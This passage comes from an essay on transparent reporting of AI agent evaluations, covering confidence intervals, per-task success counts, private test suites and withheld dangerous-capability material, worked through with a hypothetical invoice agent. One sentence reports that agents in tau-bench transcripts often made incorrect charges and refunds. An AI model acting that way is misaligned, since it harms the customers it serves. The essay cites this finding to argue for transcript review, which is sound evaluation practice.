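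The number of configurations is the hardest item for an outsider to verify, because only the developer knows which prompts it discarded. A plan published before the evaluation would help. Reuel and colleagues' records have a field for a link to such a plan, but it was empty for every benchmark.

They also point out that researchers have proposed many reporting forms that few people adopted, partly because filling them in duplicates work. A short list is more likely to be adopted. The evaluation software already stores most of these ten items in its settings and logs. The team has to add a few sentences stating the target quantity, how the tasks were selected and what else it tried.

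### The announcement in full

Suppose the company's agent handles invoices, and that it had five attempts at each of the ten tasks, with the success counts used in the section on task difficulty. The company could then publish this:

> We tested version 3.1 of our invoice agent, in the harness we sell, on 10 tasks drawn at random from 640 jobs that three customers sent us in September. The agent made five attempts at each task, each from a fresh start and without feedback, and we ran all five even after a success. Each attempt could cost up to $5. An attempt succeeded if the final ledger matched an accountant's. The agent succeeded in 30 of 50 attempts, a single-attempt success rate of 60%. For similar jobs from these customers, the 95% confidence interval is 39% to 78% (Wilson's formula with an effective sample size of 22). The agent solved 9 of the 10 tasks at least once and 2 of them every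 time. The successes on each task were 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0. A network outage ended two attempts, and both succeeded when we reran them. Counting the two as failures would lower the rate to 56%. We compared four prompts on 30 other jobs and ran only the chosen one on these 10 tasks.

The full statement is still short, but it would change some readers' decisions. The buyer in the previous section, who needed a success rate of 80%, saw a 68% probability that the agent was good enough. In the full statement, 80% falls just outside the interval, so the buyer has good reason to consider other agents.

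Other readers can use the ten counts to answer their own questions. A customer who can check the ledger and allow one retry would calculate a pass@2 of 77%, while one who needs two successes in a row would calculate a pass^2 of 43%.

The company will probably want a shorter version for its advertisement, such as "60% of single attempts (95% interval 39% to 78%); 9 of 10 tasks within five attempts". This keeps the figure the company is proud of and makes clear what it means. The advertisement should link to the full statement.

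The report should include the interval because many readers would take a bare 60% as exact, but the interval is itself uncertain and can make a rough test look scientific. Its width depends on an intraclass correlation estimated from only ten tasks, and a t interval for the same counts runs from 36% to 84%, which does include 80%. Neither interval allows for mistakes by the accountant or for customers whose invoices look different. The company can reduce the false precision by rounding to whole percentages and naming the population the interval describes. If it had picked the tasks by hand, it should give an interval only for the fixed-suite rate, here about 49% to 71%, and say that the result may not carry over to other jobs.

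*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED, Canada's innovation department, sensibly proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations but describes them incorrectly. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%, which the post explains as the range of scores to expect from another set of similar questions. The interval is actually a range for the model's underlying success rate. A second score would have its own sampling error, so the range to expect for it is wider, roughly 73% to 93%. Scores from repeated tests would therefore fall outside the original interval more often than the post's explanation implies.

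### Publishing counts without the tasks

Developers may be reluctant to publish results for each task in case the tasks leak. Later models may train on a public test set, and their scores would then no longer show how well they do on new problems. ISED concludes that evaluators have to keep a large share of their test data private to reduce this risk substantially. With ten tasks, publishing half would leave only five that no model could have seen.

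A list of success counts does not reveal the content of the tasks, however. The company can give each task a code and publish it with the task's success count, a broad description such as "foreign-currency invoice", and the time the task takes an accountant. If it keeps the same codes for every version of the agent, outsiders can compare two versions task by task.

A report on a private suite should also state how many configurations the developer tried, because a developer who sees the score can tune an agent to the suite even when the tasks are hidden.

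Transcripts are harder to release because they contain the instructions and often a correct solution. But the Princeton University researchers say transcripts must be released before anyone can check whether an agent behaved safely. When they examined transcripts from τ-bench, they found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models, which they could not have learned from the success rates alone. The company could publish the transcripts for one or two tasks it plans to retire and let an outside reviewer read the rest in confidence.

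Outsiders can't check published counts against tasks they aren't allowed to see. One remedy is for somebody else to hold the tasks, as in the voluntary programme NIST (2026) has launched, which tests models on data kept from their developers, with common metrics and scoring. A company that prefers to run its own tests could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its task files beforehand, so that an auditor could later confirm that it hadn't swapped any. The fingerprint wouldn't show that the tasks were a fair sample.

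A test for a dangerous capability may include correct instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack. ISED advises evaluators to withhold such material and to publish how they built and validated the test, with general information about its contents and possibly some synthetic examples. It distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need every detail to fix a weakness. For a hacking suite, the public could receive the number of tasks, the attempts and budget for each, and the coded success counts, and a government institute could receive the transcripts.

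Sometimes even the per-task counts would help an attacker. Five successes in five attempts on a task described as "power-station controls", at $170 per attempt, would show which model to use and how much money to set aside. The evaluator could merge such tasks into a broader category or publish only the total. It should then also publish the standard error between tasks, which readers can no longer calculate, and name the outside body that has seen the full results.

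### When "9 of 10" is all there is

A reader who has just the original announcement can be sure only that the agent completed each of nine particular tasks at least once, assuming the grading was correct. That may be enough for a safety official who only needs to know whether the agent can do such tasks at all.

A success rate from repeated attempts isn't enough for the buyer without a limit on the number of attempts, because almost any single-attempt success rate could have produced it. Other information sometimes supplies a limit. If the company says elsewhere that the evaluation cost $500 and each attempt cost $5, it made 100 attempts. If those were spread evenly, each task got ten, so the single-attempt rate is at least 8% after allowing for sampling error.

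Readers can infer little from a company's silence about retries, because nearly everyone leaves out such details. In Reuel and colleagues' records, every agentic result lacked the limits on the run, including those from evaluators with nothing to hide. Otherwise, silence might suggest that there were retries, since a company whose agent had solved nine tasks at the first try would have an obvious reason to mention it.

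Most importantly, a report should state how many attempts the agent had at each task and which of them counted. If the agent had one attempt per task, the range of 60% to 98% applies, provided the tasks were a random sample. If it had five attempts and any success counted, the range is 15% to 99.7%. The report should also state who chose the ten tasks, and from how many.

If the company won't answer, the buyer can pick ten of its own past invoices at random and run the agent once on each. At $5 per attempt, this costs $50, and the buyer also has to check the results. The interval will be about as wide as before, but it will be based on the buyer's own invoices and a known number of attempts. If the agent solves only five of the ten, the interval is 24% to 76%, entirely below the 80% the buyer needs.
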